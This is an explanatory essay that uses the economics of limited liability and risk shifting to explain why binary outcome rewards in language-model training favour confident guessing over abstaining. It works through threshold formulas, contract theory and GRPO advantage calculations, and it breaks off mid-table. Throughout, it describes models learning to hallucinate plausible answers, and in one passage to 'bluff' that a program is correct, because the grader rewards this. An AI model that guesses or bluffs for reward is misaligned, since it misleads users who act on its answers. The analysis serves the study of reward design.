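# Limited liability and language models: why outcome rewards encourage confident guessing

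## The bet a model faces when it is unsure

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Suppose a user asks one for a stranger's birthday, and the model has no reliable way to produce the date. It can guess, and be right only by luck, or it can abstain by saying something like "I don't know". Many of the scores developers use to train and compare models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can gain a point but cannot lose one. The owner of an indebted firm is in a similar position when taking a gamble, because the owner keeps the profits and leaves much of the loss to the lender. Economists call this protection from losses limited liability, and their theory of it helps explain why language models guess.

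Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the lead author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn. A model with a firm record of the birthday would presumably have repeated the same date. Researchers call plausible but false statements like these hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in a later *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, that hallucination rates have fallen a good deal since the early models. But He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, still describe plausible wrong answers as a particular risk wherever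 errors have serious consequences.

### Rewards, principals and agents

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. In post-training, developers refine it, often by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a grader gives each answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with higher rewards more likely. This does not require the model to want the reward. "The guess earns the model 0.3" means that the grader gives such guesses an average reward of 0.3, which affects whether training makes guessing more or less likely.

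An outcome reward depends only on whether the grader judges the final answer correct. *F-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training methods, gives the typical values as 1 for a correct answer and either 0 or −1 for an incorrect one. Such rewards suit tasks that a program can grade, like mathematics and coding. A binary reward is an outcome reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including abstention.

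In economic terms, the developer is the principal, who sets the reward, and the model is the agent, whose behaviour the reward should steer. The usual human example is a company's shareholders and its manager. Problems arise when the agent has information that the principal lacks and the reward does not track what the principal cares about. A model asked for a birthday fits this pattern fairly well, because the grader sees the date but not how little evidence the model had for it. A user may also act on the date. The interests of developer and user overlap only partly, and the harm from a wrong answer usually reaches the user first.

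Limited liability has a legal sense and a wider economic one. In law, it means that an investor can lose only a fixed sum, usually the money already invested. If a company fails while owing more than it owns, creditors can take the company's assets but not the shareholders' houses. Sappington, in *Limited Liability Contracts*, uses the phrase for any contract that caps the loss an agent can be forced to bear, including through bankruptcy clauses or terms that let one side walk away from a bad deal. Sappington calls the extreme case a zero-liability contract, under which the agent "has nothing to lose" by accepting. A model owns no assets and cannot go bankrupt, so only the economic sense can apply to it. In that sense, the agent's payoff cannot fall below a certain level, whatever harm its action does to others.

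### The payoffs and the threshold

Let p be the chance that the model's answer is right. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the error penalty, which some papers write as λ. Let H, the user's loss, be the harm a wrong answer does to the user divided by the benefit of a right one.

| What happens | Chance, if the model answers | Reward to the model | Effect on the user |
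|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | p | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 1 − p | −L | −H |
| Abstention | – | 0 | 0 |

No single value of H fits every case. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. They add that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models give only a ranking, with a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking implies only that H is greater than zero.

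The model's average reward for answering follows from the table:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = (1 + L)p − L

Abstaining earns 0. Answering therefore pays when (1 + L)p is greater than L, that is, when

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

The number t is the confidence threshold. Abstaining has a higher expected score than guessing when the model's confidence is below t, and the two are equal when its confidence is exactly t. In betting terms, a penalty of 3 means that guessing is the better choice only when the odds of being right are better than 3 to 1. The last column of the next table shows the average score for a guess when p is 0.3.

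| Error penalty L | Confidence threshold t | Average reward of a guess at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.8 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −6.0 |

Rearranging the formula gives the penalty needed for a desired threshold t, L = t/(1 − t). A threshold of 0.75 therefore needs a penalty of 3. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues prints 2, but the *Nature* article has 3.) The penalty rises steeply as the threshold approaches 1, so a threshold of 0.99 needs a penalty of 99.

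He and colleagues show that if a model knew its chance p of being right on every question and followed the rule exactly, it would answer only questions with p above the threshold t, so its accuracy on those questions would be at least t. They rightly call this behaviour idealised, because a model that overestimates p will answer questions where its true chance is below t, even if it follows the rule exactly.

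The rule is much older than language models. Its usual source is Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which describes the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of labelling it, a choice that became known as the reject option. For instance, a machine that reads handwritten digits could pass a smudged one to a clerk. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule this way: if an error adds a loss of 1 and a rejection adds a loss of c, the system should reject whenever its most probable label has a probability of 1 − c or less. If c is 0.25, the system labels an input only when it is more than 75% sure, just as a model should answer under a penalty of 3. When that probability is exactly 1 − c, labelling and rejecting have the same expected loss, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes.

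In Chow's setting, an engineer who knows the probabilities and the penalties can build the rejection rule into the machine. But a developer who trains a language model by reinforcement learning sets only the reward, and the model has to learn the rule during training.

### Why abstaining is never the best response to a binary grader

When L is 0, the threshold is also 0, so a guess with any chance of being right is worth more than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove a more general version of this for questions with a finite set of possible responses. They call a grader binary if it gives every response either 0 or 1, gives every abstention 0, and gives at least one response 1. A probability distribution over possible binary graders, or in exam terms over possible answer keys, represents the model's uncertainty about which responses score 1. They prove that for any such distribution,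 at least one answer has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Whichever answer key is the true one, some response other than an abstention scores 1. Across the finite list of such responses, the chances of being right therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one response has a chance above zero. Its expected score equals that chance, which is higher than the expected score of zero for every abstention.

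In the birthday case, the possible answers are the days of the year. Ignoring 29 February, a model with no information gives each day a 1 in 365 chance, the figure used in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the research. A model with some information has a better chance of being right when it answers with its most probable date.

The proof is trivial, as Kalai and his co-authors say in their preprint, but it has force because it assumes so little about the model, which may be ignorant, well informed or badly wrong about its own knowledge. They stress that it also covers models that can search the web, since a binary grader still rewards a guess when the search turns up nothing conclusive. The theorem does depend on assumptions about the grader, and it does not apply to test questions whose listed correct answer is "I don't know". One such question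 asks who planted a bomb when the text names two people running away and gives no further evidence.

The theorem also does not measure how strong the incentive is. A blind guess at a birthday scores on average 1/365 of a point more than abstaining, and by the threshold rule any penalty above 1/364 of a point for a wrong answer would make abstaining the better choice. The theorem identifies the best response to a score, but whether training leads a model to that response is an empirical question.

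### Who pays for the guess

Suppose that a model under a binary reward has a 30% chance of being right, and that a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good. So p is 0.3 and H is 3. On average the guess earns the model

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3,

while its effect on the user is

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8.

Abstaining would have given both of them 0. The reward favours the guess, which leaves the user 1.8 worse off. Economists call it risk shifting when an agent takes a gamble whose gains go to the agent and whose losses fall on someone else. It comes from a convex payoff, one that rises with good results faster than it falls with bad ones, so that extra risk raises its average. Debt and stock options also create convex payoffs. Here the model's payoff rises by 1 when the answer is right and does not fall when it is wrong.

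The same algebra gives the user a threshold of H/(1 + H), which is 0.75 here. A user who could see p would want an answer only when p is above 0.75. Under the binary reward the model's threshold is 0, so the reward favors an answer the user would not want whenever p is between 0 and 0.75. If the developer set L equal to H, the model's column in the payoff table would match the user's, and this conflict would disappear.

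### What "no penalty" means

A negative score for errors does not necessarily punish them. Adding the same constant to the payoffs for a correct answer, a wrong answer and abstaining changes the average payoff of answering and of abstaining by the same amount, so the model's choice between them stays the same. Multiplying all three payoffs by the same positive number also leaves the choice unchanged, as He and colleagues show.

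The harsher of the two outcome rewards in *F-GRPO* gives 1 to a correct answer and −1 to anything else. On a question that has an answer, "I don't know" therefore scores −1, the same as a wrong answer, so the negative score does not discourage guessing. Adding 1 to every score and then halving it gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which is the same as the binary reward. For guessing, a reward has "no penalty" when a wrong answer scores no worse than an abstention.

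For any three payoffs in which right beats wrong, the threshold is

t = (abstain − wrong) / (right − wrong).

This formula makes it possible to compare rewards that look quite different. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) sets the reward at 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and leaves the reward for "I don't know" adjustable. If that reward is a, the threshold is (1 + a)/2, so raising a from 0 to 0.5 moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 without changing the penalty for an error.

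*Abstain-R1* (2026) does the opposite on questions that have an answer. It gives −1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, to stop the model from refusing questions it could solve. The formula gives a threshold of −1, so even an answer sure to be wrong scores better than abstaining. On questions that have no answer, any attempt at one gets 0, while abstaining gets 0.3, or 1 if the model also explains correctly what is missing. The model has to judge which kind of question it faces. If it has no idea of the answer, it does better to abstain only when it puts the chance that the question is unanswerable above one half, or higher still if its explanation might not pass.

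| Reward | Right | Abstain | Wrong | Threshold t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harsher variant in *F-GRPO* | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Penalty of 3 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.75 |
| Credit of 0.75 for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| *Abstain-R1*, answerable questions | 1 | −1 | 0 | below 0 |

The third and fourth rows have the same threshold because they are the same reward on two scales. In the credit version, a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and an error earns 0. Subtracting t from each gives 1 − t, 0 and −t, and dividing by 1 − t then gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t). The last payoff is −L, so an error penalty of L gives the same incentive as a credit of t = L/(1 + L) for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues use the credit version in their experiments because people find it easier to grasp. If abstaining earns 75% of the marks, it makes sense to guess only when more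 than 75% sure. The same choice has the higher average reward in both versions, but training algorithms can still respond to the size of the numbers.

Every version of the rule compares a certain reward with a gamble, but the rule does not guarantee that the certain reward goes to the honest response. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study a case where it does not. They ask a model whether a short program is correct. The model can answer that the program has a bug and supply an input on which it fails, which a test can confirm, or it can answer that the program is correct, which no test can fully confirm. The model receives b for answering "correct", whether or not that is true, and r for a confirmed bug. When the program is faulty, they call the answer "correct" a bluff, and it always earns b. Trying to find the bug has the higher average reward only if p × r is greater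 than b, where p is the chance of finding a failing input. They describe this as Chow's rule with the roles reversed, since the honest response is now the gamble.

A developer can add a constant to all of a model's rewards more freely than a principal can change a person's pay. In the literature that Sappington builds on, an agent with no cap on losses would pay the principal a fixed fee and keep everything the work produced. The fee would not affect the agent's choices, and because the agent would bear every gain and loss, those choices would be efficient. A cap on losses prevents this arrangement because the agent could not be made to bear the shortfall in bad times, so the lowest possible payoff matters for a human agent. A model cannot turn down a contract, and the developer can raise or lower all its rewards freely. Its liability is limited to the extent that L, the gap between its rewards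 for abstaining and being wrong, is smaller than H, the user's loss from a wrong answer. A modest penalty reduces the range of questions on which the model's and user's interests conflict but does not eliminate it. If a right answer is worth 1 to both, L is 1 and H is 3, a model that is 60% sure still gains 0.2 on average by answering, while the user loses 0.6.

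## How a floor under losses rewards risk

Debt gives a firm's owners the same kind of partial protection. In *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) ask why large companies aren't each owned by one person who invests a tiny stake and borrows the rest. Part of their answer is that creditors would not lend $100 million to a firm in which the entrepreneur had invested only $10,000. The owner would have a strong incentive to choose investments with very high payoffs, even if they were very unlikely to succeed, because the owner would keep most of the gains and the creditors would bear most of the losses. They compare this to playing poker with borrowed money, with the player's own liability limited to a very small stake.

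### A firm with two projects

Suppose a firm must repay its lenders 100 when its project ends, and it has no other assets. It can choose between two projects that cost the same. The safe one yields 110. The risky one has a 40% chance of yielding 180 and a 60% chance of yielding 20. The lenders are paid first from whatever the project yields, but they cannot pursue the owners for a shortfall.

| Project | Firm's total | Owners | Lenders |
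|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 110 | 10 | 100 |
| Risky, if it succeeds | 180 | 80 | 100 |
| Risky, if it fails | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Risky, on average | 84 | 32 | 52 |

The risky project is worth 26 less in total, but it gives the owners an average of 32 instead of 10. Owners who care only about their average return will choose it, and the lenders will receive 48 less on average. Jensen and Meckling express the owners' gain from such a switch as the lenders' loss minus the fall in the firm's total value, which here is 48 − 26 = 22. Owners can therefore gain from a project that lowers the firm's total value, as long as the lenders' loss is larger than that fall.

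The owners' choice depends on how much the firm owes. If the debt is D, somewhere between 20 and 110, the safe project gives the owners 110 − D and the risky one gives them 0.4 × (180 − D) on average, so they do better with the risky project when D is above about 63. With a debt of 50, they would choose the safe project, because it would give them 60 and the risky one would average 52. They would still have limited liability, but the shortfall they could leave to the lenders would average only 18, less than the 26 that the risky project wastes.

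The owners can take advantage of the lenders only if they can change projects after borrowing. Jensen and Meckling describe an owner who promises the safe project, sells the debt at a price that reflects the promise, and then takes the risky one. Lenders who expect this will pay no more than 52 for the debt. The owners then get 52 from the lenders and keep a stake worth 32, for a total of 84. The safe project would have given them 110. The owners now bear the loss of 26, which Jensen and Meckling call the agency cost of the debt, so they would gain from a believable promise to choose the safe project. Loan agreements do contain such promises, like limits on dividends or further borrowing. But terms that protected lenders completely would have to cover most of how the firm operates, and the lenders would almost have to run it themselves.

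Language model training has no equivalent of that price. Users who expect guesses can trust the answers less or pay the developer less for them, but neither response lowers the reward the model receives for a guess, so any pressure to change falls on the developer. A simple rule against guessing would also be hard for the developer to enforce, for the same reason lenders have difficulty, because it would require knowing the model's confidence in each answer.

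Fama and Miller worked through a similar numerical example of the conflict between owners and lenders in 1972, but judged such cases "probably unimportant" in practice. They reasoned that an investment worth more than it costs generally helps both sides, since it raises the value of the shares and makes repayment more likely. Jensen and Meckling, who quote them, replied that the size of the problem is an empirical matter, and that owners can sometimes gain from projects that lower the firm's total value. Similarly, many of a model's answers both earn the reward and help the user, so the damage done by a binary reward depends on how many questions leave the model so unsure that the user would be better off without a guess.

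### Equity as an option

A call option is the right to buy something at a fixed price, called the strike price, on or before a given date. If the thing is worth V on that date and the strike price is 100, the option pays V − 100 when V is above 100. Otherwise the holder lets it lapse and gets nothing. The owners of the indebted firm are in the same position. When the debt falls due, they can pay 100 and keep the firm, or they can walk away. Their payoff is

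max(V − 100, 0),

which means the larger of V − 100 and 0.

Merton (1974), in *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt*, used this likeness to value debt that a firm might fail to repay. He explained the method in *Model Mind*, an interview with Mitchell (2004). He first valued the owners' equity as a call option on the whole firm. Debt and equity together must add up to the value of the firm's assets, so he subtracted the equity from the assets to get the value of the debt.

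Merton also points out that a full government guarantee would free a risky loan of default risk, so a risky loan is worth the same as a safe loan minus the value of the guarantee. Anyone who buys risky debt is therefore both lending money and insuring the value of the firm's assets. The insurance is a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price, and here it pays max(100 − V, 0). It costs the lenders nothing under the safe project, but under the risky one it costs them 80 with probability 0.6, or 48 on average, which is what they lose when the owners switch.

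The option view explains why owners can gain from risk even when a project's average value does not change. Suppose a firm owes its lenders 100. One project would leave it with exactly 100, and another would leave it with 60 or 140 with equal chances, so both are worth 100 on average. The first gives the owners nothing, while the second gives them 40 half of the time, an average of 20. The lenders' average falls from 100 to 80. The owners' payoff is convex because it is flat below 100 and rises above it, so spreading out the results adds to their gains without adding to their losses.

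Jensen and Meckling rely on this result, which they credit to Merton, but they caution that the pricing formulas treat the firm's value as independent of how much it owes. In their own argument, debt changes which project the owners choose, and so changes the firm's value. This caution does not affect the two examples here, which only compare payoffs on the day the debt is due.

### The binary reward has the same shape

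Let y be the result for the user, which is 1, 0 or −H as before. A binary reward pays the model

max(y, 0).

This is the owners' payoff with the strike price moved to zero. When the model answers, its average reward is p and the user's average result is p − (1 − p)H. The difference between them is

(1 − p)H,

the average loss that the reward leaves with the user. For the guess with p = 0.3 and H = 3, it is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. In Merton's terms, the user has written a put option on the result of the answer, and has received nothing for it.

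A penalty that is too small caps the model's loss, just as a small stake in a firm caps a shareholder's loss. If the penalty for a wrong answer is L, and L is less than H, the reward is max(y, −L) and the user bears the remaining loss, which averages (1 − p)(H − L). With p = 0.6, L = 1 and H = 3, this average is 0.8.

The comparison is looser on one point. The claims on a firm add up to the value of its assets, so whatever the owners gain from a switch, beyond any change in that total, comes out of the lenders' share. A model's reward and a user's harm are not shares of a common total. The reward leaves out the harm, and a guess does not transfer 2.1 points from the user to the model. The effect on the model's choice is the same, but no number of points given to the model could compensate the user.

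### An agent who can add risk at no cost

If convex pay rewards gambling, a principal might change the shape of the pay. *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2020) works out the best shape when the agent can gamble freely and the principal cannot observe the gambling.

1. The principal offers a contract that states the agent's pay for every possible level of final output. Pay can never fall below a fixed floor.
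2. The agent accepts or rejects the contract.
3. An agent who accepts chooses how hard to work. Effort is costly to the agent and raises output on average.
4. The agent learns the intermediate output, x, which is what the work will yield if the agent takes no further risk.
5. The agent may now gamble with x. Any gamble is available, provided that its average result is still x.
6. The final output, y, appears, and the principal pays according to y alone.

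Economists call the gambles in the fifth step mean-preserving because they spread out the results without changing the average. A portfolio manager can do something similar by moving into riskier investments partway through the year, after seeing how returns are going. A chief executive who expects to miss an earnings target can cut maintenance, which makes the quarter look better but creates a small chance of disaster.

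Suppose the firm's final output can be anything from 20 to 180, and the agent keeps everything above 100. At an intermediate output of 110, the agent earns 10 without gambling. The agent can instead take a gamble that yields 180 with probability 0.5625 and 20 otherwise. Output still averages 110, but the agent's average pay rises to 0.5625 × 80 = 45. The same kind of gamble at any intermediate output x gives the agent an average pay of half of x − 20. On a graph of pay against output, this is a straight line from a pay of 0 at an output of 20 to a pay of 80 at an output of 180.

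That line is the concave closure of the contract. A curve is concave if a straight line between any two of its points never rises above it, which is the opposite of convex. The concave closure is the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below the original. At each x, Barron and colleagues define its height as the largest value of

(1 − q) × v(w) + q × v(z), where (1 − q) × w + q × z = x.

Here v is the agent's payoff from a given output, w and z are two possible outputs, and q is the chance of z. The formula gives the agent's highest expected payoff from any two-outcome gamble with an average of x. Gambles with more outcomes cannot do better, because the contract never pays more than its closure, and the closure is concave, so its average over any gamble with mean x is at most its value at x.

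The principal therefore loses nothing by offering the concave closure as the contract. The agent gets the same from each intermediate output as before, but without gambling, so the agent chooses the same effort. The principal pays the same on average if both sides are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about averages, and does better if either dislikes risk. Barron and colleagues call the resulting requirement, that the agent's payoff be concave in output, the no-gaming constraint.

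Many contracts are concave, but the optimal one is linear, meaning that pay rises by the same amount for every extra unit of output. If the agent could not gamble, a principal dealing with a risk-neutral agent with limited liability would want a very convex contract that paid only for the highest outputs, because these are the best evidence of hard work and paying for anything less would be expensive. The no-gaming constraint rules this out. For any contract that bends downwards, there is a straight line that starts from the same pay at the worst output and is worth the same to the agent overall. The line pays less for low outputs and more for high ones, which gives the agent a stronger reason to work because harder work makes high outputs more likely. It also leaves a principal who dislikes risk better insured.

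The contract should still be linear in versions of the model where the agent gambles before learning the intermediate output, or where the principal enjoys risk. Barron and colleagues also show that moving output between periods is mathematically the same problem as gambling. They cite Oyer (1998) and Larkin (2014), who found that salespeople on convex bonus schemes bunch their sales together, as the theory predicts.

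### A reward with a floor that does not favour guessing

The same procedure works on the binary reward. The user's result is −H for a wrong answer, 0 for an abstention and 1 for a right answer, and the corresponding rewards are 0, 0 and 1. The concave closure of this reward is the straight line from 0 at −H to 1 at 1, which has a height of H/(1 + H) at an abstention. Replacing the reward with its closure therefore raises the score for "I don't know" from 0 to H/(1 + H) and leaves the scores for right and wrong answers unchanged. Under the threshold rule, this credit for abstaining makes the model's threshold equal the user's.

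Multiplying these three scores by 1 + H gives 1 + H for a right answer, H for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. These are the user's results with H added to each, so they give the same incentive as a penalty of H. In the table, H is 3, and the last column compares guessing with abstaining for a model with a 30% chance of being right.

| Reward | Right | Abstain | Wrong | Average gain from guessing at p = 0.3 |
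|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Linear, with a penalty | 1 | 0 | −3 | −1.8 |
| Linear, nothing below zero | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1.8 |
| Linear, scaled to a maximum of 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.45 |

In the last two rows, the model can never score below zero, just as under the binary reward, but guessing still lowers its score on average. A developer can therefore keep the floor as long as the reward for abstaining is high enough. The model then has that reward to lose if it guesses, much as owners with a large stake in a firm have their stake to lose.

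For a firm, this solution is expensive. A linear contract has to pay the floor at the worst possible output and rise from there. Suppose the floor is zero, the contract gives the agent a tenth of every extra unit of output, and the worst possible output is 20. An agent with an average output of 110 then earns 9 on average. If the worst possible output were −90, the same agent would earn an average of 20 for the same work, while still getting a tenth of each extra unit. Economists use the term "rent" for pay beyond what an agent needs to accept the job. Barron and colleagues find that, for any given effort, expected pay grows without limit as the worst outcome gets worse. They also find that the principal responds by offering weaker incentives and accepting less effort, and that in the extreme the best contract induces almost no effort.

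A developer does not face this trade-off, because reward points cost nothing. If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the developer can score a right answer at 100, an abstention at 99 and an error at 0. A firm could hardly pay a manager on those terms. Developers can therefore fully adopt the linear scheme that firms can only approximate, at least as far as the budget is concerned.

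In the last row of the table, a right answer earns only 0.25 more than an abstention, which may be too little incentive to work. If the developer also subtracted 0.3 for long reasoning, a model that needed long reasoning to find the answer would score higher by abstaining at once, even if it was sure to succeed. With scores of 4, 3 and 0, the model would still gain 0.7 by finding the answer, after the same penalty. Scaling all three scores therefore preserves the choice between guessing and abstaining only if the reward has no other terms or the developer scales those too.

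### How far a guess resembles these gambles

A guess is mean-preserving, leaving the user's average result unchanged, only when p is exactly at the user's threshold, H/(1 + H). A guess lowers that average when p is below the threshold, as the firm's risky project lowered the firm's value, and raises it when p is above. The agent in the theory can also choose both the gamble's possible results and their chances. A model can choose between candidate answers, but the chance that each is correct depends on what the model has learned.

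These differences change the reason for choosing a linear reward. In the theory of Barron and colleagues, any concave contract is enough to stop the gambling, and a linear one is best because it gets the most effort for the money. For the model, a concave reward that is not linear can also discourage useful answers. Suppose that H is 3 and the developer scores a right answer at 1, an abstention at 0.9 and an error at 0. No model would guess blindly, but a model that was 80% sure would also abstain, even though its answer would have been worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 to the user on average. This problem doesn't arise in the theory, where no gamble improves the average, so an agent who turns one down never hurts the principal. With only three results to score, the model's threshold for answering matches the user's if and only if the reward is linear in the user's result, so both arguments lead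 to the same scores.

The main model of Barron and colleagues also leaves out a scheme that developers can use, in which the principal asks the agent to report the intermediate output and then punishes any gap between the report and the final result. They exclude it because, in many jobs, there is no single moment when the agent knows the intermediate output but not the final result. A financial adviser, for instance, learns and invests continuously. When a language model answers a question, there is such a moment, after the model has composed its answer and before the grader has marked it. The developer can ask for a statement of confidence at that point and score it. According to Barron and colleagues, such reports would not remove the need to deter gambling in their setting, and linear contracts would still be optimal if both sides were risk-neutral.

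Barron and colleagues also consider the case where gambling costs the agent something. The best contract is then slightly convex, because the cost itself discourages small gambles, and it approaches a straight line as the cost falls to zero. This gives developers little reason to keep a convex reward, because writing a made-up date takes a model about as much work as writing "I don't know".

### When a floor does not raise risk

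Limited liability does not lead to excessive risk under every contract. The economist James Malcomson argued in 2009 that a manager with limited liability need not take riskier decisions if the principal designs the contract with the manager's incentives in mind. Barron and colleagues reach a compatible result. In their main model, the agent's pay has a floor, but the agent gains nothing by gambling under the best contract. They note that Malcomson's general model assumes the principal can make pay depend on the decision itself as well as on its outcome.

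This argument applies to language models because it depends on the design of the pay rather than any trait of the agent. A grader can usually distinguish an abstention from an attempt, so the developer can reward abstaining directly, as the reward of 4, 3 and 0 does. But Malcomson's argument does not support the binary reward, which gives abstaining the same score as being wrong. It suggests that the zero for abstaining contributes to guessing as much as the zero for being wrong.

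Another objection is that stock options, despite their convex payoff, do not always make a manager bolder. Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, solved the investment problem of a risk-averse manager who holds a call option on the assets he manages. The manager sometimes chooses less volatile investments than he would for his own account, and giving him more options makes him reduce volatility further. The volatility he chooses grows without limit only when the assets have lost most of their value.

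The floor makes risk attractive, but an option also magnifies every movement in the assets. If a fund stands at 110 and the manager's option pays whatever is above 100, a fall of 5 in the fund, less than 5%, halves the option's payoff from 10 to 5. NYU Stern's *Managerial Risk Incentives*, a set of lecture slides on Carpenter's model and later work, explains that a manager whose pay consists largely of options may hold safer assets to offset this magnification. The firm with two projects can illustrate the effect of risk aversion. If a manager in the owners' position valued a payoff of m at the natural logarithm of 1 + m, the certain 10 from the safe project would be worth about 2.4 and the 40% chance of 80 only about 1.8, so the manager would choose the safe project despite its lower average payoff.

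Evidence from actual firms is mixed, according to *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*. It cites studies, including Guay (1999) and Shue and Townsend (2017), that link increases in stock options to more volatile share prices. It also counts Carpenter's paper among those arguing that options can make undiversified managers more cautious, because these managers value the options at less than their market price.

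Carpenter's result depends on the manager's dislike of risk, but training on average reward doesn't make a model risk-averse. By that measure, a guaranteed reward of 0.3 and a 30% chance of a reward of 1 are equally good. According to the lecture slides, if the manager could offset the option through trades in a private account, risk aversion would no longer restrain them, and their best strategy would be to make the assets as volatile as possible. The problem would then have no solution, because more volatility would always be better. A model trained on average reward resembles this manager more than the cautious one.

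Under a binary reward, any agent that prefers more reward to less will guess, however strongly it dislikes risk, because it gives up nothing by guessing. The cautious manager in the firm, by contrast, gives up a certain 10 by choosing the risky project, and so is worse off if the project fails.

Once errors carry a penalty, risk aversion could affect the decision to answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, a cautious person who is 60% sure might well prefer to say "I don't know", but a model trained to maximize average reward would still answer. A developer who sets the penalty below the user's loss therefore cannot rely on the model's caution to make up the difference.

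## How training turns the reward into a habit of guessing

The cautious manager in Carpenter's model compares the value of each gamble before choosing one, but a language model can learn to guess without making any such comparison. If guesses score better than abstentions on average, reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to guess, even if nothing in it represents the scoring rule.

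### Comparing responses within a group

Developers often train models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method. A model's policy is the mapping from a question to the probabilities of its possible responses, and policy-gradient methods adjust that mapping directly. For each training question, GRPO takes four steps.

1. The model writes several responses to the same question. It picks its words partly at random, so the responses differ.
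2. The grader gives each response a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. The result is the response's advantage.
4. The algorithm changes the model's parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A larger advantage produces a larger change.

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they vary. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) uses Dr. GRPO, a variant without this division, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

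Suppose a model responds to one question eight times, with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. Under a binary reward, the group's mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125. With an error penalty of 1, it is (1 − 5)/8, or −0.5.

| Reward | Group mean | Advantage of the right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Advantage of each abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
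| Penalty of 1 for errors | −0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Credit of 0.5 for abstaining | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

The binary reward treats errors and abstentions alike, so the algorithm discourages a made-up date as much as an honest "I don't know". The penalty for errors scores them below abstentions. The credit for abstaining produces the same pattern of updates at half the size, so penalties and credits remain equivalent in training except for step size.

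Each response's advantage depends on the mean reward of all eight, so changing the score for abstaining also changes the advantage of a right answer. Here the credit for abstaining lowers that advantage from 0.875 to 0.75. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, calls this a coupling problem. It considers a credit that grows as questions get harder, which would weaken the signal from right answers on the questions where they are rarest.

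### From a lucky answer to a habit

The binary reward treats errors and abstentions equally, but it still favors attempting an answer when the model is unsure. The model can't choose to be right, only whether to attempt an answer, and one lucky attempt raises the average for all attempts. Under this reward, the six attempts in the group have an average advantage of about +0.04, while the abstentions have −0.125. With a penalty of 1 for errors, the attempts average −0.17 and the abstentions have +0.5.

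With a penalty of L for a wrong answer, each abstention in this group has an advantage of (5L − 1)/8, which is positive when L is above 0.2. At L = 0.2, the confidence threshold is 0.2/1.2, or one in six, which matches the share of attempts in the group that were right. Chen and Li prove more generally that abstaining has a positive advantage on average exactly when the share of attempts that are right is below L/(1 + L). Subtracting the mean reward therefore produces the threshold rule, although the model never calculates the threshold.

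They also follow the process over time in a simplified model. Let a be the chance that the model attempts the question. If its chance of success, p, stays fixed, a changes at the rate

a(1 − a) × [(1 + L)p − L].

The expression in square brackets is the average reward for answering. Under a binary reward it equals p, the chance of success, so attempts become more common whenever p is above zero, and faster when p is larger. The odds of attempting an answer grow about 110 times as fast on a question with p = 0.3 as on a blind guess at a birthday, where p = 1/365.

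Most of the pressure to guess therefore comes from questions on which guesses often succeed. If a model learned about each question separately, it might still abstain fairly often when asked for a birthday. Real models use the same parameters for every question, so a habit of guessing formed where guesses often succeed can spread to questions where they rarely do. Shared parameters also make the simplified model's detailed predictions unreliable. Chen and Li construct a case in which abstaining has a positive average advantage but becomes less likely, because the same parameter also controls the other responses.

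### Groups with no right answer

On a question far beyond the model, all eight responses may be errors or abstentions. A binary reward scores them all 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0, and training on the group doesn't push the model to abstain more often. If a model guessed a birthday at random eight times, about 98% of such groups would contain no right answer. In the other 2%, training would reinforce both the date that happened to be right and the act of guessing.

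When the advantage is zero, the rewards contribute nothing to the update, but the model may still change. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that GRPO usually includes another term that pulls the model back towards an earlier version of itself, and this term still operates.

A penalty gives these groups a signal, but the division by the standard deviation removes its size. Take six errors and two abstentions.

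| Error penalty L | Error, mean subtracted | Abstention, mean subtracted | Error, after division | Abstention, after division |
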